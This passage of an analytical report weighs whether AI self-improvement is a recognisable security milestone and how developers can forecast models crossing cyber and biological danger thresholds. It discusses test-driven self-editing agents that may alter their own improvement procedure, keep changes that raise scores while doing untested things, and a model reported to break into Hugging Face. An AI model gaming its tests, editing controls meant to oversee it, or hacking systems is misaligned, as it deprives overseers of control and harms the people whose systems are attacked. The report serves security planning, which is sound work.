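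Steady improvement is easier to defend up to SL3, because RAND designed those controls for companies to add step by step. For secure buildings and chips, a gradualist could argue that developers order new ones every year and could raise the standard with each order. That would reduce the need to forecast when a model will reach a capability milestone, but developers would pay for strong protection at some sites that never hold a dangerous model.

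## Is self-rewriting a single recognisable milestone?

A developer needs to know when its AI will begin to improve itself only if the developer is waiting until then to build sites to a high security standard, instead of building every new site that way. Such a developer needs a definition of self-improvement and a way to tell that a model has met it. This is difficult because "self-rewriting" can mean editing the program around a model, changing the model's weights, or doing the research that leads to the next model. AI agents were already editing their own code in 2025, but at the end of November 2026 no AI could build its own successor without human help.

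### Programs that edit their own code

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a strict version of this idea in 2003. His Gödel machine is a program that may rewrite its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the change will increase its expected utility (roughly, how well it is likely to do at its goal). Such proofs are extremely hard to find for a large program acting in an unpredictable world. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody had a feasible way to build anything like it until powerful language-model agents appeared.

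*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), by Jenny Zhang and colleagues, replaces the proof with tests. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are language models with instructions and tools for editing files and running programs. It repeatedly selects some of these agents as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system then tests the new agents, adds the successful ones to the archive and discards the others. It keeps many agents instead of only the best one because a mediocre agent may lead to a much better one.

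Giving up the proof weakens security. A Gödel machine could make only changes that it had proved useful for its goal, although the goal might still be bad. An agent that relies on tests can keep a change that improves its score but also does something the tests don't cover.

Zhang and colleagues' agents cannot change how the system maintains the archive or selects parents, so whoever runs this outer loop can stop it, inspect each version or return to an earlier one. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* explains that two other systems, Hyperagents (2026) and the Gödel Agent (2025), can also edit the procedure by which they improve themselves. A developer that uses such a system needs a separate control that the agent has no permission to change.

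Other variants change when the editing happens or how the system chooses what to keep. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while repairing software. It also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine (2026), which guides its search with a measure based on clades. A clade is an ancestor and all its descendants, so the measure covers the parent agent and the line of agents it produces.

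If a developer's trigger for stronger security were "the system edits its own code", it would have been met in 2025. It would also have applied to small research prototypes whose underlying models were no more dangerous than before. Better tools may help an agent get more out of its model, but they don't change the model itself.

### Models that change their own weights

A self-adapting language model writes material for its own training, which changes its weights. In a simple version, the model attempts many problems, a program keeps the correct answers, and training on those answers makes the model more likely to produce similar ones. The model doesn't have to understand its own weights, because it affects them only through the training.

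It is hard to say when a model that learns this way has begun to rewrite itself. Somebody has to choose the problems, start the training, decide when to stop and approve the result, and a developer can hand these jobs to the model one at a time. "The model changed its own weights" could therefore describe anything from an ordinary training run that uses some text written by the model to a system that retrains itself with nobody watching.

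A developer can draw a much clearer line around permissions, because the model's account either can or can't overwrite the stored weights, and the developer decides which. The developer can record the date it grants this permission, require a person to approve each new version, and repeat its safety tests before anyone uses the retrained model, since earlier results may no longer apply.

Giving a model permission to retrain itself is a recognisable event, but it is little evidence of what the model can do. A developer could give a weak model that permission and withhold it from a very strong one.

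### Measures of how much research AI does

AI research includes writing code, choosing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. AI has taken over some of these tasks much faster than others, so developers try to measure either the share of the work that AI does or how much AI speeds it up.

Anthropic uses an index to track the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". In September 2026, it estimated that this share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the figures partly depend on how well Claude judges Claude's work.

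Even an accurate figure for AI's share of the work would be hard to convert into a speedup. Suppose AI did 26% of the work instantly, while people did the rest one task after another at their old pace. The whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). At 50% it would go twice as fast, at 90% ten times, and at 95% twenty times. A steady rise in the share could therefore produce modest gains for a long time and much larger ones near the end. The real figures will differ, because people also use AI for the tasks they lead and because computers need time to run experiments.

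Counts of code suggest larger gains. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher gets done. The argument assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

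Suppose research output is the product of coding and everything else, with equal weight on each. Eight times as much code would then yield about 2.8 times as much research, the square root of eight. If coding had only a quarter of the weight, the same increase in code would yield about 1.7 times as much research.

Surveys give the highest numbers. In informal polls, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In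 its own May survey, METR (2026) asked about the value of people's work separately from its speed. For example, someone might use AI to make ten charts in the time one used to take, even though the team needed only one.

Controlled trials should be more reliable, but they can underestimate the gains from AI. In February, METR (2026) reported that many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of the developers it surveyed had also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks that probably gained most, so its results are likely to be too low.

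### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far comes from METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's internal research, published on 5 November 2026. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, data on training efficiency and computing, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

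To measure how fast capabilities were improving, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. In extracts from the study quoted in thezvi's post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR also limits the estimate to well-specified tasks, and Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report its warning that progress on messier tasks may not have sped up as much.

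METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less certain of its estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. METR thought other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025.

One possible cause is a change in how developers train models. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, seemed to be the reason. They improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. A company's progress could therefore speed up because it had adopted a better training method, without any self-improvement loop. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may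 have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look faster by comparison.

METR's figure of 1.9 is higher than earlier estimates partly because METR had more data. In September, Anthropic had found no sustained twofold acceleration. In that month's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document that accompanies the model), it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, and in the card for Haiku 5.5 it estimated about 1.7. Infobae reports that METR's figure is higher because it included unreleased models. People who looked only at public models would have seen less progress.

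Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic had the right to redact the public version of the study and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. That is a serious reason, but the public still has to rely on METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's own team partly disagreed about what the evidence meant.

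The study also shows how hard it is to tell whether a company has passed even a numerical milestone. Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already. A strict reader could disagree, because if progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, AI alone has raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the old rate. But 1.9 is an average since October 2025, and METR thinks AI's contribution has grown since then, so the current effect could be larger. McCandlish promised a separate Anthropic analysis of where the company stands against its policy.

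METR found that the speed-up came mainly from AI helping people rather than working alone. CNA reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. According to Global News, Amodei wrote on 30 November that models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future.

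### When the loop would sustain itself

AI can speed up research without starting a runaway process. Each improvement may help with the next one, but the next one may also be harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out when the first effect would outweigh the second, so that progress would keep getting faster even if the developer added no more staff or computing. The paper calls this "self-sustaining acceleration".

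Their basic model follows algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a model to a given level of ability. Better efficiency affects later progress in two ways. It changes how easy the next improvement is to find, and it produces more capable AI, which can do more of the research. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

a + b × c > 1

where

- a is the percentage change in the improvements researchers find each year when efficiency rises by 1% and AI's ability stays the same;
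- b is the percentage change in those improvements when AI's ability rises by 1%;
- c is the percentage change in AI's ability when efficiency rises by 1%.

The total has to exceed 1 because a larger quantity needs larger gains to keep growing at the same percentage rate. Once efficiency has doubled, researchers must find twice as much improvement a year to maintain the old rate. The table shows what happens for three values of the total if efficiency is growing by 100% a year today.

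| Efficiency compared with today | Yearly growth if the total is 0.8 | If it is 1 | If it is 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 times | 87% | 100% | 115% |
| 4 times | 76% | 100% | 132% |
| 8 times | 66% | 100% | 152% |

In industries from farming to semiconductors, a is well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find. Historical studies of software and AI suggest that efficiency gains there also need other feedback loops to sustain them. The result therefore depends heavily on how much improvements in AI contribute to research.

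Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch index to roughly estimate that each additional point of AI capability would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for AI progress to become self-sustaining. AI engineers' reports of their own gains suggest the figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. If these gains compound, a ten-point improvement makes research about 2.4 times as productive, but a self-sustaining loop would require about a fourfold increase.

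By this estimate, the loop was not self-sustaining in September 2026. But the estimate is weak, because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts and the studies of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues review differ widely. For the whole training process, efficiency improves 3.5-fold a year in one study and tenfold in another. Cunningham and colleagues also see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

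METR's finding of a doubled pace does not show whether the condition has been met. The condition concerns what would happen if a developer stopped adding inputs altogether, which no leading company has tried. Anthropic was still adding computing power, and METR ruled out only that Anthropic's training computing had begun to grow faster.

Good expected an "intelligence explosion" as soon as machines could design better machines. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, however, AI progress could slow even after AI took over all the research, if improvements became hard enough to find. A loop in which people still did some of the work could also sustain itself, as long as better AI raised their output enough. Full automation of research and a self-sustaining loop are therefore different milestones, and either could come first.

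### Bottlenecks and temporary spurts

A loop that meets the condition this year may fail it next year, because AI might run short of data, computing, or human judgement about which ideas are worth trying. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. If AI produced ideas much faster than the company could test them, the supply of chips would limit the rate of progress.

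Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help with some parts of training much more than others, which could cause what they call "growth spurts". Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 55, and training becomes about 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that process no longer needed any computing, training would only be twice as efficient as before. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stall, unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

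METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding changed several times during the study. Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, as thezvi points out, so outsiders cannot judge which one might come first.

AI progress might also speed up only where answers are easy to check, such as in optimising algorithms, mathematics and much of programming. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this narrow acceleration from one that also covers the broader abilities that most of the economy depends on. A narrow acceleration could still be a serious security problem. It is usually easy to check whether a hacking attempt has worked, so hacking may well be among the abilities that speed up. Help with biological weapons could lag, since it depends partly on slow laboratory work.

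### Possible definitions of the milestone

The table lists definitions a developer could use, with the date AI met each one or the evidence that AI had not.

| Definition | Met? | Date or evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program rewrites itself after proving that the change is useful | No | Later systems use tests instead of proofs |
| An agent edits its own code and keeps changes that pass tests | Yes | 2025, *Darwin Godel Machine* |
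| An agent can also edit its procedure for improving itself | Yes | 2025 to 2026, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents |
| A model changes its own weights | Unclear | Depends on which decisions people still make |
| AI leads most of a developer's research | Not by August 2026 | 26% at Anthropic, by its own rating |
| AI doubles a developer's pace of progress | Disputed | November 2026: total pace 1.9 times the old rate, perhaps 80% of the increase due to AI |
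| A developer produces new generations five times as fast as in 2024 | No public evidence | METR's high figure for Anthropic is about 3, on a different measure |
| AI builds its successor without human help | Not by 30 November 2026 | Amodei's statement |
| The loop sustains itself without more staff or computing | Probably not by September 2026 | About 9% per index point, compared with the 15% needed |

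Some of the definitions also change over time. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* reported that in 2025 Anthropic planned extra protections for a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic's current threshold is a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers. That is a much later point, so a plan based on "automated research" would have meant something different in 2025 than it does now.

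Evidence that a model has not reached a milestone can also be thin. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim in a February Risk Report that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6, and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research.

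### What a plan that waits for self-rewriting would wait for

People who think the change is gradual can point to most of the record so far, in which AI moved from writing short pieces of code to leading about a quarter of the research at one company by August 2026. Nobody can name the day Anthropic's research became self-improving, and METR found that people still directed the work. On this view, a plan that waits for "self-rewriting" has no clear trigger. The developer would do better to name specific changes, such as the first time an agent is allowed to run experiments without approval, and attach a protection to each.

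Other people expect gradual progress until AI self-improvement becomes self-sustaining. They can point to the rising return that Cunningham and colleagues describe and to METR's failure to find clear bottlenecks. Chan and Huamani report METR's concern that the gains from using AI to improve AI could start to compound. If so, that point is a real milestone, and not having security ready by then would be very harmful.

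But a developer might not notice passing this point, because growth just after it would look almost the same as growth just before. If the total in the condition were 1.02, a doubling of efficiency would raise the growth rate by only about 1.4%. If it were 0.98, the rate would fall by about as much. METR had unusually good access to Anthropic's data, yet its confidence interval still ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which is too wide to distinguish the two cases.

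The point at which the loop sustains itself depends on the developer as well as the model. Two companies could use the same model, and the loop might sustain itself only at the one with enough chips for experiments. A thief who stole the weights would get a very capable research assistant but not the computing needed to run the same loop. A test of the model alone therefore can't show whether a developer has reached this point. The developer also has to examine its own research process. It can slow the loop by limiting how much computing its AI researchers may use.

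A developer can adjust its security plans for the faster pace without deciding whether its models have begun to rewrite themselves. Suppose its safety margin used to give it 12 months between a warning result and the feared ability. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, the same margin gives it about 6.3 months, and a measure that takes nine months to put in place will be almost three months late. At 1.3 times the old pace, the margin would last about 9.2 months, barely enough for that measure. At three times, it would last four months.

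The protections against the three kinds of self-rewriting can also be tied to different events. A developer can have one in place by the day it first lets a model edit its own code, another by the day it first lets a model retrain itself, and the third by the day it first lets a model lead research, even if the loop never becomes self-sustaining.

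## Can a developer forecast when a model will cross a threshold?

A developer decides when to first let a model retrain itself, so it can schedule the security for that step without a forecast. But it doesn't control when a model in training becomes able to break into networks or help build a weapon. For security measures that take a long time to put in place, it has to estimate in advance when that will happen, including how early it plausibly could.

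The estimate usually combines three forecasts. The developer first forecasts the new model's training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, usually as log-perplexity. It then uses the loss to forecast the model's score on, say, a test of hacking, and uses that score to judge how much harm somebody could do with the model. Errors in each forecast carry over into the next, and the later forecasts also depend on more things the developer doesn't control.

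### Training loss

Loss is the easiest of these to forecast because it is an average over a huge number of predictions, and it tends to fall smoothly as developers add data and computing. Researchers train small models, fit a curve known as a scaling law, and extend it to the size they plan to build. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the most widely used form:

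loss = E + A/p^a + B/d^b

Here p is the number of weights in the model, d is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Researchers estimate E, A, B, a and b from the small models.

Even these curves have misled people. In 2020 researchers concluded in an influential study that developers should increase model size much faster than data, and as a result, early language models were trained on too little data. In 2022 another group concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

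To find the source of such trouble, Lourie and colleagues fitted curves to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested the curves on a model with 268 million. The most important factor was how thoroughly they tuned the training settings. With 4 combinations of settings at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64, the law was visible but imprecise, and it became accurate only with 256. They also warn that extending a curve compounds small errors.

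For example, suppose the avoidable part of the loss shrinks in proportion to the amount of computing raised to the power −0.05, but a developer estimates the exponent as −0.06. With 10 times as much computing, its forecast of the avoidable loss is about 2% too low. With 1,000 times as much, it is about 7% too low, which is still a small error compared with those discussed below.

### Test scores

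A lower loss doesn't reliably bring a higher score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined how scores on 46 language tests from an earlier study changed as loss improved. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of the tests, or 39%. On the other 28, scores fell, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated or showed no trend.

The results also depended on small choices. A developer has to measure loss on some body of text, and for one question-answering test, switching from web text to computer code reversed which of two training sets looked better. Of the ten tests that appeared in two separate studies, at least three followed a different trend in each study. These were mostly ordinary language tests, so the 39% may not apply to hacking or biology. Lourie and colleagues also think better techniques may overcome some of the difficulty.

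*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict test scores from the training records of publicly available models. Its average error on 66 tests was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models and tests that were not in its training data. This is encouraging for tests on which models are already improving, but it's less clear how well the method would work for a dangerous ability that no earlier model has shown.

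Developers also have to forecast elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompts, tools or further training. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a model's release date, rather than its training loss, to predict a general skill rating, then used that rating to predict a test score. They first checked their methods against the records of 38 models. In February 2025 they forecast that by the start of 2026, a general agent with little elicitation would solve 54% of the software problems in the SWE-bench Verified test, and a state-of-the-art agent would solve 87%.

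A developer could therefore forecast the date of a model correctly and still be off by 33 points on what its users can get from it. Pimpale and colleagues say their forecast might be too conservative because it left out recent gains from giving models more computing power while they work on a problem.

### Sudden jumps and the choice of metric

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers argued about whether anyone could forecast new abilities. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which appear suddenly above a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives multi-step reasoning and some coding tasks as examples. According to *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), Deep Ganguli and colleagues argued, also in 2022, that if abilities appear unpredictably, dangerous ones might too. In 2023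 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests.

A task with many steps shows how scoring can create a jump. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models with a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it describes in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting each step right and stops at its first failure.

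| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 4 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 9 | 3% |
| 95% | 15 | 19% |
| 98% | 23 | 52% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

Someone who recorded only complete attacks would see almost no successes until the model was about 90% reliable at each step, and then a steep rise, even though counting completed steps would have shown the model improving all along.

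Schaeffer's point is encouraging for forecasters, but a jump in the all-or-nothing score can still be dangerous. For many threats that score is the one that matters, because a thief who completes 31 of 32 steps may get nothing. AISI reports both that score and the gradual measure. A developer should track the gradual measure for early warning and to estimate when complete attacks will begin to succeed.

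Newer work suggests that some jumps are real, or at least that a better metric doesn't remove them. Lourie and colleagues (2026) cite research in which careful scoring reduced the irregularity without eliminating it. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) adds chance as a cause. In its experiments, researchers trained many models of each size to add numbers, varying only the random seed, which sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. At many sizes, the models split into a group that could handle longer sums and a group that could not. Whether ability seemed to grow smoothly with size or to jump depended on the seed.

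A frontier developer usually can't afford to repeat its largest training run with different seeds, so it may not know which kind of result it has. It is uncertain whether large general models split in this way, since the models studied were trained on arithmetic.

### Forecasts of biological danger

Forecasters have underestimated AI's scores on biology tests and overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The institute asked them when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, and most expected this after 2030.

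Tests by the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. A developer that had scheduled its security work around that forecast could have planned to start after models already had the ability.

The experts' median estimate of the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists' score. In a separate scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their models' weights closed and prevented users from bypassing safeguards, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA screened their customers and orders. Someone who stole the weights could avoid the AI companies' protections.

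A laboratory trial in mid-2025 tested the link between scores and danger more directly. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the rest could also use several AI models, some without their biological safeguards. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 77 forecasters had expected.

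| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median forecast, virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median forecast, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, everyone | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two results is not statistically significant. If the groups were about equal in size, the results amount to five people in one group and four in the other, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit. But the result is hard to reconcile with the 27% that forecasters expected, and the virologists, who knew the laboratory work best, made the least accurate forecasts.

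Less reassuringly, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recovering a virus. Writing a plan takes different skills from carrying it out, which could explain much of the disagreement.

The forecasters in Active Site's trial also started with a median risk of 0.3% for a similar outbreak in 2028, although the virology milestone that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5% had already been reached. The two surveys had different participants and slightly different questions, but people's estimates of the risk that a score implies may be as unstable as their forecasts of the score. After learning the trial's results, 26 of the 65 forecasters who answered again lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it.

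### Forecasts of software skill

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. This is a little less dramatic than it sounds because, as a reader pointed out below the post, the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 therefore solved five, and earlier models had already solved three between them.

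In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters to predict METR's 80% time horizon at the end of the year. This is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best model's horizon at the time of the question was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours from the experts and 3.5 hours from the superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

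An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months, roughly the long-run trend from 2019 to 2025. AISI puts the doubling time since late 2024 at 4.2 months on METR's tasks, and at that rate the horizon would have reached about 6 hours by the end of December. The panel seems to have expected the recent acceleration to fade.

The same experts gave even odds that a model would reach eight hours by 2030, while superforecasters gave even odds that one would by 2028. At 4.2 months per doubling, a model would reach eight hours less than six months after Mythos Preview. The trend could slow, so the panel may still be right, but a security planner would want to know what rate each expert assumed.

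### A cyber trend that changed twice

AISI measures hacking in a similar way. Its testers give models self-contained tasks that require finding and exploiting a weakness, and estimate how long each task would take a human expert. In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

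When AISI left out any single model, its estimate of 4.7 months stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That range could easily give a planner false confidence, because it reflects how well the curve fits past models, not whether the next one will stay on it.

The measurements are also uncertain. AISI's testers timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, although it allows up to 100 million in its simulated network attacks and finds that recent models keep improving beyond that. AISI says its data can't show when AI will reach any particular threshold.

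Suppose a developer decides that hacking becomes dangerous at tasks eight times as long as its current model can manage. That is three doublings away, so its models would cross the threshold in 24 months at the November rate and in about 14 at the February rate. The 10-month difference is about as long as RAND allows for moving to SL3. The table shows the latest month in which the developer can start work on each of four security measures.

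| Lead time of the measure | Latest start at 8 months per doubling | Latest start at 4.7 months per doubling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | Month 23 | Month 13 |
| 9 months | Month 15 | Month 5 |
| 12 months | Month 12 | Month 2 |
| 30 months | 6 months ago | 16 months ago |

A developer that planned a 12-month project in November would have scheduled it to begin a year later. By the February revision, only 11 months would have remained before the crossing, so the project would have finished a month late even if work had begun that day. With a hypothetical doubling time of 3 months, which would be in line with the direction of AISI's revisions, the crossing would come in month 9.

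The developer can also misjudge the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous. If the danger begins after two doublings instead of three, a model crosses the threshold 8 months earlier at the slower rate and 4.7 months earlier at the faster one. Better data on the trend would not correct this mistake.

Forecasting matters most for measures that take between several months and two years, such as RAND's SL3 controls. The developer should start the 30-month measure immediately at either rate, and it can leave the one-month measure for at least a year.

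### Whether the order is easier to forecast than the dates

A developer that can't forecast dates can still predict fairly safely which danger within a single area will come first. Models will almost certainly manage four-hour hacking tasks reliably before eight-hour ones, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels are based on the same logic.

Forecasts have a poor record of predicting the order in which different areas reach their milestones. Most participants in the biology survey expected the virology milestone after 2030, while the AI 2027 security forecast predicted that AI would double the pace of AI research by December 2026. Together, these forecasts put the AI research milestone years before the biology one, but test results arrived in nearly the opposite order. The comparison is rough because the forecasts came from different people answering different questions.

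By August 2025, three developers had taken precautions because their models might have reached their thresholds for biological weapons, according to METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

| Area | Strong evidence from tests | Evidence from outside the tests |
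| --- | --- | --- |
| Biology | April 2025: o3 matches the best team of virologists | Mid-2025: no significant help to novices in a laboratory |
| Cyber | Spring 2026: Mythos Preview completes all of AISI's longest tasks | July 2026: OpenAI's model breaks into Hugging Face |
| AI research | No agreed test | November 2026: METR finds Anthropic's progress 1.9 times as fast, partly because of AI |

Models crossed the threshold in cyber first, judging by what they have done, even though their test scores crossed it first in biology. One likely reason is that hacking happens entirely on computers, so a model that can hack in a test can often hack outside it. A biological weapon also needs materials, equipment and skilled hands. A developer should therefore expect less time between a worrying test result and real harm in cyber than in biology, and set a larger safety margin there.

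The AI research threshold is the hardest to forecast because forecasters disagree about what a given result would mean. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would speed up after several hypothetical test results, and METR reported significant disagreement over how to interpret them.

Uncertainty about the order strengthens the case for starting with general protections, such as keeping the weights from being copied.

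### Planning with unreliable forecasts

Forecasts of the largest milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), are even harder to check. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND. Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, and RAND's researchers directed, checked and revised it. Since AGI has not arrived by the review's definition, nobody has a record of forecasting it correctly. The forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In one 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. The first median had been 2060 a year earlier.

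Sarma and colleagues recommend that planners treat forecasts as scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely. They also recommend naming events that would make planners reconsider, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. These events would be useful signals for adjusting a plan, but they would probably come too late to start constructing a secure building. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge in their review that, under the shortest timelines, planners may face the most important decisions before the evidence arrives.

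A developer that treats a forecast as a scenario still needs probabilities, because it has to decide whether a crossing in 12 months is likely enough to justify paying for security measures. But it can use a rough range, which the table of start dates shows is enough for the slowest measures.

European regulators now ask companies for such a range. Measure 1.1, point (2)(c), of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires each signatory's safety framework to include "estimates of timelines when Signatories reasonably foresee that they will have a model" above the highest risk tier that any of their existing models has reached. Signatories must give these estimates for each danger for which they have defined tiers, justify them, and state their assumptions and uncertainties. They may give time ranges or probability distributions, and may draw on surveys or on forecasts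 made with other companies. The EU's AI Office receives the whole framework, without redactions.

One possible format is METR's template, in which a company gives, for each danger, the dates by which it sees a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of exceeding its current tier. A company that accepts a 10% risk of being late can use the 10% date in the timing rule, but the EU provision does not require it to work out when to start on each safeguard. A company could forecast a crossing in 12 months, list a safeguard that takes 30 months, and still have supplied the required estimate.

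Signatories must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the following year. AISI's cyber trend changed twice in about six months. But the Code also requires an earlier assessment if a company has reasonable grounds to think its framework is no longer adequate. Its examples include a model that is likely to develop materially different capabilities, so a company whose models had just exceeded its forecast would have good reason to revise the estimate immediately.

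## Can a crossing be recognised when it happens?

A company can revise an outdated forecast only if it notices what its models can now do. In biology, no single test is likely to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), advises developers to judge the results of several tests together, but acknowledges that it is still unclear which combination is enough. Its members broadly agree that a model crosses the threshold when it gives non-experts "significant" help with a biological weapon, but not on how much help is significant. Recognising a crossing therefore depends partly on judging whether the evidence is strong enough, and test results often understate what a model can do.

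### Why a test gives a lower bound

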